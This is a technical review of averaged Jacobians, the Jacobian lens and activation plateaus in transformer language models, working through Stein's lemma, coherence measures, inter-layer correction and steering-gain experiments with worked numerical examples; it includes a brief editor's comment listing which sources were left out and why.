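Averaging squares prevents cancellation. *JLD* (2026) does this for image encoders, networks that turn an image into a set of vectors. For 100 unlabelled images, it computes gradients $g$ of the encoder's output with respect to activations after the first block, averages the matrices $gg^\top$, and keeps the 64 directions with the largest eigenvalues. Since $gg^\top$ is the same for $g$ and $-g$, opposite gradients reinforce each other. Across 153 image perturbations with equal pixel error, the length of the activation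 change within these directions ranked the changes in output far better than the length of the whole activation change. Because squaring removes the sign, this method can estimate the size of a response but not its direction.

### The average slope and the best-fitting slope

Yan and colleagues connect averaged Jacobians to linear regression. In one dimension, let $h$ have probability density $p$. If $f(h)p(h)$ vanishes far from the origin, integration by parts gives

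$$\mathbb{E}[f'(h)] = \int f'(h)\,p(h)\,dh = -\int f(h)\,p'(h)\,dh.$$

For a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the derivative of the density is $p'(h) = -\frac{h-\mu}{\sigma^2}\,p(h)$. Substituting this in,

$$\mathbb{E}[f'(h)] = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f(h)(h-\mu)]}{\sigma^2} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(f(h),h)}{\mathrm{Var}(h)},$$

which is the slope of the least-squares line. The same argument in many dimensions gives

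$$\mathbb{E}[J(h)] = \mathrm{Cov}(f(h),h)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1} = W^*,$$

where $W^*$ is the matrix of the best affine fit. The result is known as Stein's lemma. For Gaussian inputs, averaging derivatives and fitting a line to inputs and outputs lead to the same matrix.

For example, $f(h) = h^3$ has derivative $3h^2$. For a standard normal $h$, the mean of $h^2$ is 1 and the mean of $h^4$ is 3. The average derivative is therefore 3, which equals the regression slope $\mathbb{E}[h^4]/\mathbb{E}[h^2]$. Because $f$ is not linear, even the best-fitting line leaves 40% of the variance in $h^3$ unexplained.

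Now suppose that half the inputs lie very close to +1 and the other half very close to −1. The average derivative is still near 3, but the regression slope is near 1, because the line through $(-1,-1)$ and $(1,1)$ fits almost all the data. Which slope is better depends on the intervention.

| Intervention | Actual change in $h^3$ | Average derivative | Regression slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise 1 to 1.1 | 0.331 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
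| Change −1 to 1 | 2 | 6 | 2 |

The average derivative suits small changes around real activations, while the regression slope suits changes that replace one typical activation with another, at least when the output depends only on the activation being changed.

### Bias in Qwen3-8B

Yan and colleagues divide the error of the averaged Jacobian into two parts. The nonlinear part, $\varepsilon_{\text{lin}}^2$, is the mean squared error that remains with the best affine fit. The non-Gaussian part is the gap $W^* - \mathbb{E}[J]$ between that fit's matrix and the averaged Jacobian. This gap is zero for Gaussian activations. Yan and colleagues found that both parts shrank in Qwen3-8B as the source layer approached the target layer, and they report that the measured total error supports the theory. They suggest that the larger error in early layers explains the Jacobian lens's poor readouts there.

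Their formula for the total error is

$$\varepsilon_{\text{lin}}^2 + \lVert W^* - \mathbb{E}[J]\rVert_F^2,$$

where the second term adds up the squares of all the entries in the gap. The first term is a squared output, while the second is a squared slope, or output per unit of input, so the two are not comparable. The second term should multiply the gap by the input's deviation from its mean:

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert f(h) - \mathbb{E}[f(h)] - \mathbb{E}[J](h-\mu)\rVert^2 = \varepsilon_{\text{lin}}^2 + \mathbb{E}\lVert (W^* - \mathbb{E}[J])(h-\mu)\rVert^2.$$

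The two terms add without a cross term because least-squares residuals are uncorrelated with the input.

For the cube with inputs at ±1, the line fits exactly and the slope gap is 2, so both formulas give a squared error of 4. If we measure the input in units ten times smaller, the inputs become ±10, and the slopes become 0.1 for the line and 0.3 for the averaged Jacobian. The squared gap falls to 0.04, but the averaged Jacobian still predicts ±3 where the true outputs are ±1, so the squared error remains 4.

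This matters when comparing layers, because activations tend to get longer with depth. A map from short early activations to the final layer needs larger entries than a map from long late ones, so some of the decline in the squared gap could come from this change in scale. The trend in the nonlinear part doesn't have this problem.

### Activations are not Gaussian

Ostrow and colleagues object to using the Gaussian form of Stein's lemma at all, because transformer activations have heavy-tailed outlier coordinates, with a few values orders of magnitude larger than the rest. This objection counts against reading the lens as a regression. Yan and colleagues already include non-Gaussianity as a source of bias, so the two groups disagree about how large that bias is.

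Real activations may also occupy only a thin part of activation space. *How to track your tangent space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues, 2026) models them as lying on a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the residual stream. At each activation, it splits the Jacobian into a tangent part, for perturbations along the surface, and a normal part, for perturbations that leave it. It proves that the network's behaviour on real activations does not determine the normal part of the averaged Jacobian.

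For example, suppose every real activation has the form $(x, 0)$ and the network computes $x + cy$. Its output on real activations is $x$ whatever the value of $c$, but its Jacobian is $(1, c)$. A regression on real activations could not determine $c$, since $y$ never varies. The Jacobian's dependence on $c$ is a problem for reading activations, because $c$ doesn't affect the output on real ones. But it is useful for predicting interventions, since adding 1 to $y$ changes the output by $c$, and steering vectors may well push activations off the surface.

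Mackey and colleagues found that much of the lens's power came from the normal part in Qwen 2.5 7B, OLMo 2 7B and Llama 3.2 3B, and that a lens built from the tangent part alone performed substantially worse. They had expected the tangent part to carry most of the useful signal. The individual tangent parts were about as large as expected from their number of dimensions, but they cancelled when averaged, so their average shrank in the middle and late layers, particularly in Qwen and Llama.

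Projecting each activation onto its own tangent space and then applying the ordinary averaged matrix worked much better. In Qwen, it improved five of the six readout tasks and matched the original on the sixth. This projection changes with the text, but averaging the projected Jacobians merges all the projections into one matrix. The results depend on an estimate of the tangent space, which Mackey and colleagues made by carrying differences between neighbouring token embeddings forward through the network.

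They also derive what the tangent average means in an idealised model where an activation is a sum of perpendicular concept vectors in nonnegative amounts. If the amount $a$ of a concept follows a half-normal distribution (the positive half of a bell curve centred at zero) with scale $\sigma$, the average Jacobian sends that concept's vector to

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[a\,(f_{\text{with}} - f_{\text{without}})\big],$$

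where the difference is between the outputs with the concept present and with it removed. Dividing the difference by $a$ gives the slope of a chord, like those in the previous section. Since the mean of $a^2$ is $\sigma^2$, the formula is a weighted average of these chord slopes, with weights proportional to $a^2$. In this model, an average of infinitesimal effects also describes the average effect of removing a concept entirely. Mackey and colleagues caution that the model is too strong to reflect the true geometry of language models.

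### Fitted linear maps

Researchers fitted linear maps between layers before the Jacobian lens existed. In *Jump to Conclusions* (2023), Din, Karidi and colleagues used linear regression to predict a later layer's activations from an earlier layer's. For the tuned lens (2023), Belrose, Furman and colleagues trained an affine map for each layer so that its unembedded output matches the model's final token probabilities. Both methods learn from pairs of activations and outputs and need no derivatives of the model's later layers.

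A fitted map can exploit correlations that an intervention would break. Suppose that some fact about the text, $c$, is a standard normal number. An activation stores a noisy copy, $h = c + n$, where $n$ is independent noise of the same variance, and the model computes its output directly from $c$ through another token. The regression slope of the output on $h$ is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(c,\,c+n)}{\mathrm{Var}(c+n)} = \frac{1}{2}.$$

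Adding 1 to $h$ doesn't change the output, because the model never uses $h$. The Jacobian is 0, and so is its average.

The average Jacobian and the regression slope differ in this example even though every variable is Gaussian. Stein's lemma requires the output to be a function of $h$ alone, and Yan and colleagues treat the average future activation as such a function. In a transformer, later activations also depend on the other tokens, which often carry related information. The lemma then applies to the average output for a given $h$, whose derivative is 1/2 in this example. Backpropagation computes a different derivative, with the other tokens held fixed. Gaussian activations are therefore not enough to make a fitted map interchangeable with an averaged Jacobian for predicting interventions.

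### Coherence

Ostrow and colleagues propose a different account of what the lens measures. For a direction $v$ of length 1, they express the size of the averaged response as a product of three numbers:

- The magnitude $a(v)$ is the mean length of the response over all contexts and all lags, where a lag is the number of tokens from source to target.
- The lag coherence $\rho_\tau(v)$ is the fraction of this length that survives averaging over lags within each context.
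- The context coherence $\rho_c(v)$ is the fraction of the remaining length that survives averaging over contexts.

Suppose the responses at two lags are 4 and 2 in one context, and 1 and −3 in another. Their mean length is 2.5. Averaging over lags gives 3 and −1, whose mean length is 2, so the lag coherence is $2/2.5 = 0.8$. Averaging 3 and −1 gives 1, so the context coherence is $1/2 = 0.5$. The averaged Jacobian's prediction is therefore $2.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.5 = 1$, while a typical response is 2.5 times as large.

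The largest singular value of the averaged Jacobian is therefore

$$\sigma_1 = \max_{\lVert v\rVert=1}\rho_c(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,a(v).$$

The lens favours directions whose effects are large, change little from token to token and are similar across texts. This formula follows from the definitions and holds for any collection of matrices, so it is true for every model. Experiments can show whether the favoured directions remain coherent on new text, and whether all three factors contribute.

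Ostrow and colleagues tested this in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3 14B. They built lenses from the middle block to the last, using 512 Wikipedia articles and lags of 1 to 128. They then measured the 50 leading directions on news, dialogues, poems, contracts and recipes. Each factor declined steadily from the first direction to the last, and in every model the lens directions were more coherent than random ones. Directions chosen in three other ways, including principal component analysis (which finds the directions of greatest variance), showed much less order. The principal components had large magnitudes, though, and in Qwen3 14B they matched the lens directions from about the fifth onwards. Each model had only one lens, fitted at one depth on one dataset.

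They could control the factors separately in small two-layer transformers trained on synthetic sequences. Each sequence depended on three hidden variables that moved around rings of states. When the variables differed in how long they persisted, which changes the magnitude, the lens ranked them in the predicted order in every training run. When they differed in how fast they rotated, which changes the lag coherence, the ranking matched the prediction in every run at the first layer and in all but one at the second. Predictions for context coherence were less exact. For a variable whose effect should have cancelled completely across contexts, the transformers' responses were much more consistent than the theory predicted.

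An effect that alternates between +1 and −1 from one token to the next averages to zero, but reversing the sign at every other lag before averaging recovers it. Ostrow and colleagues generalise this to a family of lenses that weight lag $\tau$ by $e^{-i\omega\tau}$, where $\omega$ sets the rate of change that the lens picks out. The ordinary lens has $\omega = 0$. In the synthetic task, changing $\omega$ revealed the variables that rotated at the matching speed. These lenses still lose effects that cancel across contexts rather than across lags.

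A coherent direction can also account for little of the variance in activations. The size of the response to a perturbation along $v$ does not determine how much activations vary along $v$, and Ostrow and colleagues prove that this share of the variance can be arbitrarily small or large. Consistent with this, Gurnee and colleagues found that the part of an activation they could build from a few lens vectors never accounted for more than 10% of the activation's variance.

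### How similar Jacobians are across inputs

Skifstad and colleagues compared Jacobians from different inputs directly. At each layer of Gemma 2 2B, they computed 50 Jacobians of a single block at the last token and compared every pair. They kept only the $m$ largest singular values, placed them in a diagonal matrix $\Sigma$, and put the corresponding output directions in the columns of $U$. Their similarity score is

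$$\mathrm{sim}(J, J') = \frac{\lVert (U\Sigma)^\top U'\Sigma'\rVert_*}{\lVert\Sigma\rVert_F\,\lVert\Sigma'\rVert_F},$$

where the numerator is the sum of the singular values of the matrix inside. A score of 1 means that the output directions line up and have matching strengths.

For arbitrary prompts, the similarity reached about 0.8 in early and late layers and was lower in between. For prompts about the same concept, such as clouds, it was more consistent across layers, at around 0.5 in the intermediate ones. Skifstad and colleagues take this as support for reusing one Jacobian per layer in a steering controller.

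High scores do not guarantee similar predictions, because the formula ignores input directions. Consider

$$J = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad J' = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both matrices affect only the first output coordinate, with strength 1, so their similarity is 1. But the first matrix maps the perturbation $(1, 0)$ to $(1, 0)$, while the second maps it to zero. The similarity is also 1 for $J$ and $-J$, which predict opposite responses to every perturbation and average to zero. A direct test would multiply the same perturbation by each Jacobian and compare the resulting vectors, including their signs and lengths.

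Each score also describes only a single block. A map from an early layer to the final layer multiplies the Jacobians of many blocks, so modest differences in each can accumulate. Any such map also includes the intermediate layers, where the similarity is lowest.

The controller uses the Jacobian at an average activation, which can be quite different from an averaged Jacobian in the sense of this section. For $h^3$ with standard normal inputs, the derivative at the average input is 0, while the average derivative is 3.

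Fernando and Guitchounts averaged the Jacobians of each block, but their one-token contexts remove an important source of variation. In such a context, the token's attention weight on itself is always 1, regardless of any perturbation. In ordinary text, the same token's weight on itself might be 0.1 in one sentence and 0.6 in another, so the strength of the path through its own value vector would vary sixfold. Their averages include neither this variation nor any effects on later tokens, so they can't show how well one matrix would work across real contexts.

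### Averaging within one relation

A narrower set of inputs should have more similar Jacobians. Hernandez and colleagues relied on this in 2023 when they averaged Jacobians over a few examples of a single relation, such as the instrument a musician plays. They model the network's behaviour on each example as a shared affine map plus noise, and assume that the noise and its derivative both average to zero, so the mean Jacobian is an unbiased estimate of the map's matrix. The assumption fails if the examples differ systematically from other instances of the relation, for instance if the chosen musicians are all famous and the derivative is different for obscure ones.

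If the Jacobians within a relation partly cancel, their mean shrinks. This could be another reason for the scaling factor $\beta$, which Hernandez and colleagues attributed to layer normalisation. They also tested whether the map could be used to edit the model's answers. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* cites earlier work as finding a consistent relationship between faithfulness and the causal effects of such edits, but it did not test that relationship for its own matrices in GPT-J and Llama 7B.

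The relation may matter less than this method suggests. Rohweder and colleagues built a Jacobian lens from subjects in a neutral prompt that mentioned no relation. At a fixed layer, this lens ranked the model's answer highly for exactly those relations that had faithful linear maps. Their preferred explanation is salience, meaning how readily a subject's representation evokes the answer. If a country's activation already strongly evokes its capital, many prompts can draw on the same direction, and a Jacobian averaged over those prompts will retain that direction.

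<!-- Note for the editor: I did not draw on the Gurnee et al. page (S8). The researcher's note says the paper was refused as "not to be used", with an instruction not to look for it at another address, and nothing here shows that this has been cleared. The section describes the lens through Yan et al. and other papers, takes the thousand-prompt figure from your outline, and leaves out Gurnee et al.'s own variant tests. Earlier sections cite the same page, so they may need checking too. Hernandez et al.'s numerical faithfulness and editing scores and the value of β are missing because the pages do not give them. The short descriptions of the tuned lens and Din et al. come from general knowledge, not from a supplied page. -->

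## Predictions compared with measured responses

Researchers test a Jacobian's predictions by perturbing an activation, running the later layers and comparing the measured change with $J\delta$. The predictions work well for small perturbations, both across one layer of Llama 3.1 8B and across the full depth of GPT-2 Large. The response to large perturbations can be quite different. When researchers gradually shift an activation towards one from another text, the output often barely changes at first and then changes sharply.

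### The next layer's response

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, by Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, examines how a layer responds to the vector that the previous layer adds to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, the vectors that adjacent layers add tend to oppose each other, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. The pattern develops during pretraining, and GPT-2 and Phi don't have it.

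Let $a$ be the vector that one layer adds at a token and $b$ the vector that the next layer adds. Patrawala and colleagues tested whether the second layer reacts to the first by scaling $a$ by $1+\alpha$ in the second layer's input. A dose of $\alpha = 1$ doubles $a$, and $\alpha = -1$ removes it. The first-order prediction for the second layer's new contribution, $b(\alpha)$, is $b + \alpha Ga$, where $G$ is the Jacobian of that layer's contribution, without the identity term. The researchers checked 46 such Jacobians at doses spaced 0.1 apart and found an error of around 5% for $|\alpha| < 0.1$.

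The 5% error is relative to the change in what the second layer adds, $b(\alpha) - b$. That change excludes the copy of the perturbation carried forward by the residual connection, so the copy can't make the error look smaller. But when the layer cancels most of a perturbation, the error is a much larger percentage of the total response. Suppose a perturbation has length 1, the layer's contribution changes by −0.80 along it, and the Jacobian predicts −0.84. The error is 5% of the change in the layer's contribution. After the layer, the stream has changed by 0.20 and the predicted change is 0.16, so the error is 20% of the total response.

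The error also stays at 5%, which is odd because the relative error of a correct derivative should shrink as the dose gets smaller. The most likely explanation is the spacing of the doses. The only dose on the grid strictly between −0.1 and 0.1 is zero, where the relative error is undefined because nothing changes. The 5% figure probably describes $\alpha = \pm 0.1$, in which case it gives no information about smaller doses.

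If the error were also 5% at smaller doses, the slope would be slightly wrong, perhaps because the intervention changed several tokens and the Jacobian covered only one. If rounding were the cause, the error would grow as the dose shrank. *Chaos in reason* shows the effect of rounding in a model running in 16-bit arithmetic. Below a certain size of perturbation, the measured change stops shrinking and settles at about 0.0005, the spacing between neighbouring 16-bit numbers at the typical size of the model's activations. Repeating the check at doses of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.025 in 32-bit arithmetic would separate these explanations. If curvature causes the 5% error, the error should also be roughly 25% at $\alpha = 0.5$.

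### A straight cosine curve

Patrawala and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between $a$ and $b(\alpha)$ for doses from −1 to 1, on five randomly chosen tokens at each of several layers. The similarity falls almost linearly as the dose rises, so the second layer's output points more against the first's as the first layer writes more. This is good evidence that the second layer's output depends on the first's, but it doesn't show that the response is proportional.

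Cosine similarity discards the length of $b(\alpha)$ and reflects only one direction out of 4,096, so it can change linearly with dose even when the response is not proportional. For example, if $b(\alpha)$ always has length 1 and its cosine with $a$ is exactly $-0.2 - 0.3\alpha$, its component perpendicular to $a$ is 0.995 at a dose of −1, 0.980 at zero and 0.866 at 1. Compared with its value at zero, that component is 0.015 higher at −1 and 0.114 lower at 1, whereas a proportional response would give equal and opposite changes. Even an exactly proportional response usually gives a slightly curved cosine plot, because the length of $b(\alpha)$ changes with the dose.

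At larger doses the correction weakens, with some exceptions, whereas a fixed Jacobian predicts that it keeps growing with the dose. According to the main text, the weakening starts at more than double the original contribution, but the appendix gives $\alpha > 2$, which is more than triple. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that the mechanism saturates. Normalisation would have a similar effect, because once $(1+\alpha)a$ dominates the residual stream, the second layer's output approaches what it would add for $a$ alone, which need not oppose $a$ as strongly.

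### Which directions the layer corrects

The Jacobian can show whether the layer shrinks everything the previous one wrote or cancels only parts of it. For a small perturbation $\delta$, the layer opposes $\delta$ when $\delta^\top G\delta$ is negative. This number stays the same if one replaces $G$ with the symmetric matrix

$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}(G + G^\top),$$

which has perpendicular eigenvectors. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue −1, a perturbation of length 1 makes the layer add −1 in the same direction, which cancels it. An eigenvalue of 0.5 means that the layer adds half as much again.

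In 50 cases where the second layer opposed the first, Patrawala and colleagues took the 50 eigenvectors along which $a$ was largest. The eigenvalues of these eigenvectors clustered near −1 and near 0.5. In 50 cases without opposition, the eigenvalues had a single peak at zero. The second layer therefore seems to remove some of what the first wrote and strengthen other parts. Patrawala and colleagues propose that layers write candidate features and the next layer removes the wrong ones, but they don't test this.

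Two things limit the result. The fifty directions account for only a little over 15% of the variance of $a$. And $S$ leaves out part of the response. The matrix

$$G = \begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

turns every perturbation through a right angle, so the response is as long as the perturbation, yet $S$ is zero. An eigenvalue of zero therefore doesn't mean that the layer ignores a direction, and one of −1 doesn't mean that cancellation is all that happens. *Chaos in reason* cites evidence that rotation dominates the Jacobians of early layers in large models, while those of late layers are nearly symmetric. The opposition between layers is strongest in the first two-thirds of the model, so the omitted part may be large where it matters most.

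### Self-repair

At $\alpha = -1$, which deletes the first layer's contribution, the cosine becomes positive. The second layer adds back some of what the intervention removed, most strongly in early layers. This is an example of self-repair, in which later parts of a network partly compensate for a deletion.

Self-repair makes a Jacobian's prediction inaccurate only if the repair varies nonlinearly with the size of the intervention. Suppose an attention head adds 1 to a logit, and later layers counteract 40% of any change in the head's output. The true derivative includes this counteraction, so it correctly predicts that deleting the head lowers the logit by 0.6. Now suppose the later layers respond only after the head has lost more than half its output, and make up 0.4 when the head is fully deleted. The slope at the clean activation is 1, so the derivative predicts a fall of 1, but the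 measured fall is still 0.6. Halving the head's output distinguishes the two cases, because the logit falls by 0.3 in the first and 0.5 in the second.

The dose experiment by Ahmad and colleagues supports the linear version in most of the directions they tested. For Llama 3, the cosines at $\alpha = -1$ are not enough to decide the question, because they show that the second layer's response points towards what is missing but not how much of it the layer restores.

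### From any layer of GPT-2 to a final score

In *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge*, Nettasinghe and Joseph (2026) predicted how strongly an injection at each layer would move a score at the end of the model. They used ten classification tasks, including sentiment, toxicity and irony. For each task and layer $k$, they took the difference between the two classes' mean activations at the last token and scaled it to length 1 to get a concept direction $v_k$. The score is the component of the final activation along the last layer's concept direction.

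The prediction multiplies the Jacobians of the blocks between the injection and the output, using only 32 directions per layer instead of all 1,280 dimensions of a GPT-2 Large activation. Nettasinghe and Joseph kept the concept direction and 31 others that a perturbation along it tends to reach as it passes through the blocks. They found these 31 by following the injected direction forward through average Jacobians. Using them predicted the gains better than using 31 random directions, and keeping more than a modest number of directions made little difference.

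They computed a predicted gain, the change in score per unit of injection, for each layer on one set of prompts, and averaged it over the prompts. They then measured the gain on a separate set by adding and subtracting $\varepsilon v_k$ in the full model:

$$g_k = \frac{\bar y(+\varepsilon) - \bar y(-\varepsilon)}{2\varepsilon}, \qquad \varepsilon = 0.1,$$

where $\bar y$ is the average score. The table gives the agreement between predicted and measured gains across layers, averaged over tasks. Spearman correlation compares only the ranking of the layers, while Pearson correlation measures how closely the two sets of gains follow a straight line.

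| Model | Mean Spearman correlation | Mean Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.995 | 0.997 |

The improvement holds for the average but not for every task, since some tasks were already highly predictable in the smaller models.

These high correlations don't show that GPT-2 is linear, because subtracting the two runs cancels any quadratic term in the response. If the score changes by $g\varepsilon + c\varepsilon^2$, the formula returns exactly $g$, however large $c$ is. The measured gain is therefore close to a true slope, and the chain rule already guarantees that the full product of Jacobians gives the true slope on the same prompts. The experiment adds evidence that 32 directions are enough and that the average slope carries over to new prompts. The weaker results in the smaller models probably reflect effects outside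 the 32 directions or differences between prompts, rather than a more curved response.

Both correlations would stay the same if every prediction were ten times too large. They also need to be compared with a baseline in which the blocks only copy the injection forward. The gain at layer $k$ would then be the dot product of $v_k$ with the final concept direction, which probably rises towards the end of the model as the directions become more similar. On tasks where the measured gain also rises steadily with depth, this baseline might rank the layers almost perfectly. The tasks with broad plateaus or peaks in the middle layers are a better test of the method.

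Nettasinghe and Joseph freeze the context by holding the activations of all tokens but the last at their original values. This is exact for their intervention at the last token, because earlier tokens can't attend to it. But steering often adds a vector at every position, which also changes the last token through its attention to earlier ones. The frozen-context model doesn't include these indirect changes.

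### Spreading an injection over several layers

The predicted gains also suggest how to divide an injection among layers. Nettasinghe and Joseph define its energy as the sum of the squared doses. If the response is linear, the cheapest way to change the score by $y$ is to make each layer's dose proportional to its gain:

$$u_k = \frac{y\,g_k}{\sum_j g_j^2}.$$

For two layers with gains of 3 and 1 and a target of $y = 1$, the doses are 0.3 and 0.1, and the energy is 0.10. Equal doses of 0.25 take an energy of 0.125, and injecting only at the second layer takes 1.

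In GPT-2 Large, this schedule needed the least energy, or tied for the least, on every dataset and at every target from 0.05 to 0.2. Equal doses at all layers often needed two to five times as much, and injecting at the last layer alone frequently needed more than ten times as much. The overall amplitude of each schedule was found by running the full model until the score reached its target. The comparison therefore supports the predicted proportions between layers but does not test the predicted size.

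The injections in all of these tests were much smaller than the distance between ordinary activations. They had a length of 0.1 in the main gain measurements and at most 0.5 in a wider sweep. All three models also belong to one family from 2019, with an older form of normalisation and ungated MLPs. Adjacent layers in this family don't show the opposition found in Llama 3, so the pattern may not carry over to newer models.

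*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) compares first-order predictions with measured logits after small changes to weights. Changing a weight matrix by $\Delta$ shifts that layer's output by $\Delta x$, where $x$ is the layer's input, so the change acts like an activation perturbation that varies with the text. The paper concludes that the first-order shift in logits is a reasonable model for weight changes of the sizes it uses.

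### Plateaus around real activations

In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) used far larger perturbations. They took ten-token texts, changed the last token's activation near the start of GPT-2 small, and compared the next-token probabilities before and after. In one version, they rotated the activation in a random direction while keeping its length fixed. The probabilities barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°, which moves the activation by 68% of its length. When they started from random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations, the probabilities began to change immediately.

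They call the flat region around a real activation a plateau. Part of the flatness comes from the measure they plotted, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of probabilities. For small changes, this divergence grows with the square of the change in logits. If two tokens start with equal logits and one logit rises in proportion to the dose, the divergence is 0.03, 0.12 and 0.43 when that logit has risen by 0.5, 1 and 2. Even a perfectly linear model would therefore produce a curve that starts flat. The contrast with random starting points is better evidence because it uses the same measure for both kinds of starting point.

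Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, avoided this problem by measuring the distance between final-layer activations. They took two prompts that differ only in the last token and recorded that token's activation after the first layer, calling it $A$ for the first prompt and $B$ for the second. They then ran the first prompt with $A + \alpha(B-A)$ in place of $A$, for 50 values of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. If the response were linear, the distance would increase at a constant rate with $\alpha$.

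For the prompts "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in", the output of Qwen2-0.5B barely changed, jumped, and then barely changed again. For prompts ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", it changed at a nearly constant rate. In the dissimilar pairs, the difference between the logits of the two prompts' top predictions showed the same jump, so the model's predictions also changed abruptly.

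Janiak and colleagues then tested 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts in models from the OLMo and Qwen2 families with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jump was steeper in larger models and after more training, and models with random weights gave nearly straight curves. They saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma. When they made the change after the seventh layer of Qwen2-1.5B instead of the first, the curve was smoother but still had a clear jump.

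A Jacobian taken at $A$ can't predict such a jump. Suppose the output follows the curve $1/(1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)})$, which rises from 0.007 to 0.993 as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1. The slope at the start is 0.066, so the linear prediction for the whole move is 0.066, but the actual change is 0.987. Using the slope at the midpoint, 2.5, would overpredict the change by a factor of about 2.5. A straight distance curve doesn't guarantee a good prediction either, because the response could change direction while its length grows steadily.

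### How depth sharpens the jump

Shinkle and Heimersheim (*Activation plateaus*, 2025) examined which layers of GPT-2 Large produce the jump. They moved an activation from one prompt's value to another's and recorded the result at every later layer. Each additional layer made the plateaus flatter and the boundary between them steeper, and early layers contributed somewhat more than late ones.

A small amount of bending per layer is enough to produce this. Suppose each layer maps a position $x$ between the two activations to

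$$x - \frac{0.2}{2\pi}\sin(2\pi x).$$

Suppose every layer applies the same function, which leaves 0, 0.5 and 1 unchanged and has a slope of 0.8 at 0 and 1 and 1.2 at 0.5. For a move from 0 to 1, the slope at 0 predicts 80% of the true change across one layer. Across ten layers it predicts only $0.8^{10}$, or 11%, while the slope at 0.5 grows to $1.2^{10}$, or 6.2. A Jacobian can therefore predict changes fairly well over one layer and badly over many, even though no single layer responds abruptly.

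Shinkle and Heimersheim then moved the activation while holding either the attention outputs or the MLP outputs constant. Fixing the attention outputs changed the curves little, but fixing the MLP outputs eliminated the plateaus. They also repeated the basic experiment in the version of GPT-2 Large from which Baroni and colleagues had removed normalisation, and got almost the same curves. This agrees with Baroni and colleagues' finding that removing normalisation did not detectably improve gradient-based estimates.

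The overall size of each MLP's Jacobian also peaked sharply at the boundary. This fits the earlier path formula, since a Jacobian computed on the plateau misses the steep part of the path that contributes most of the change. A more direct test would measure the Jacobian's effect along the direction of movement rather than its overall size.

Plateaus could also help explain why Hernandez and colleagues had to multiply their averaged Jacobians by a number greater than 1. They computed every Jacobian at a real activation. If real activations tend to lie on plateaus, these matrices will underestimate the effect of replacing one subject with another. Averaging over more examples wouldn't help, because the new examples would lie on plateaus too.

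### Random and real directions

Heimersheim and Mendel explain plateaus as a form of error correction. Models seem to store more features than an activation has dimensions, so features interfere slightly with each other, and it would be useful for later layers to ignore any feature change below some threshold. A random perturbation changes many features a little. A perturbation towards another real activation concentrates on fewer features, so it should cross the threshold at a smaller size, as it did in their experiment.

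Lee and Heimersheim later pointed out a flaw in this comparison. A perturbation from $h$ towards another activation $h'$ is $\alpha(h'-h)$, which adds some of $h'$ but also removes some of $h$. The random directions had the same problem. The measured effects therefore combined sensitivity to the new direction with the effect of weakening the original activation. Heimersheim has since added a note to the 2024 report saying that he is less confident in this result, but he did not withdraw the evidence for plateaus.

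Lee and Heimersheim used a baseline that doesn't involve $h$ to test directions from sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rebuild each activation from a few feature directions. Whether these directions affected GPT-2's output more or less than the baseline depended on the type of autoencoder. Directions from autoencoders that used fewer features at a time had larger effects. So meaningful directions don't always affect the output more than random ones.

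In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) built artificial activations by adding up such feature directions. These did not have plateaus like those around real activations. Plateaus seem to depend on more than a plausible set of features, at least when autoencoders find the features.

Low sensitivity to random directions may have a simpler cause. If a Jacobian strongly shrinks most directions, as the low effective ranks reported by Fernando and Guitchounts suggest, a random perturbation will have little effect even in an exactly linear model. Nonaka's thesis proposal, *Activation Plateaus in Residual Networks* (2026), defines a plateau as the connected region around an activation in which the output stays within a chosen distance $r$ of its original value. A linear map also has plateaus by this definition. If it multiplies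 a direction by 0.01, the plateau extends to a distance of $100r$ in that direction. The linear response grows steadily all the way to the plateau's edge, so only the shape of the response curve can distinguish a threshold from a weak but proportional response. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), described earlier, tried to test for thresholds more specifically by comparing how two directions combine.

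### Small doses and large ones

The results look contradictory only if one ignores the sizes of the perturbations. The table sets the main experiments side by side.

| Experiment | Part of the model | Perturbation | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrawala and colleagues | One layer of Llama 3.1 8B | About 0.1 times the previous layer's contribution | Predicted and measured change in the next contribution | Error of about 5% |
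| Nettasinghe and Joseph | Each layer to the end of GPT-2 Large | Length 0.1 along a concept direction | Predicted and measured gains across layers | Spearman correlation of 0.995 |
| *Chaos in reason* | Input to middle layers of a 1.5-billion-parameter model | Small and random | Length of the response at different doses | Power of 0.993, where 1 is proportional |
| Heimersheim and Mendel | Second block to the output of GPT-2 small | Rotation of up to 180° | Next-token probabilities before and after | Little change up to about 40° |
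| Janiak and colleagues | First layer to the last in OLMo and Qwen2 | Up to a full swap of one activation for another | Distance from the clean output | A jump between dissimilar prompts |

In the layer that Heimersheim and Mendel perturbed, two activations are typically about 50 units apart, so an injection of length 0.1 covers only about 0.2% of the distance between them. A response can easily be proportional over that range and still jump halfway along the path from one activation to the other.

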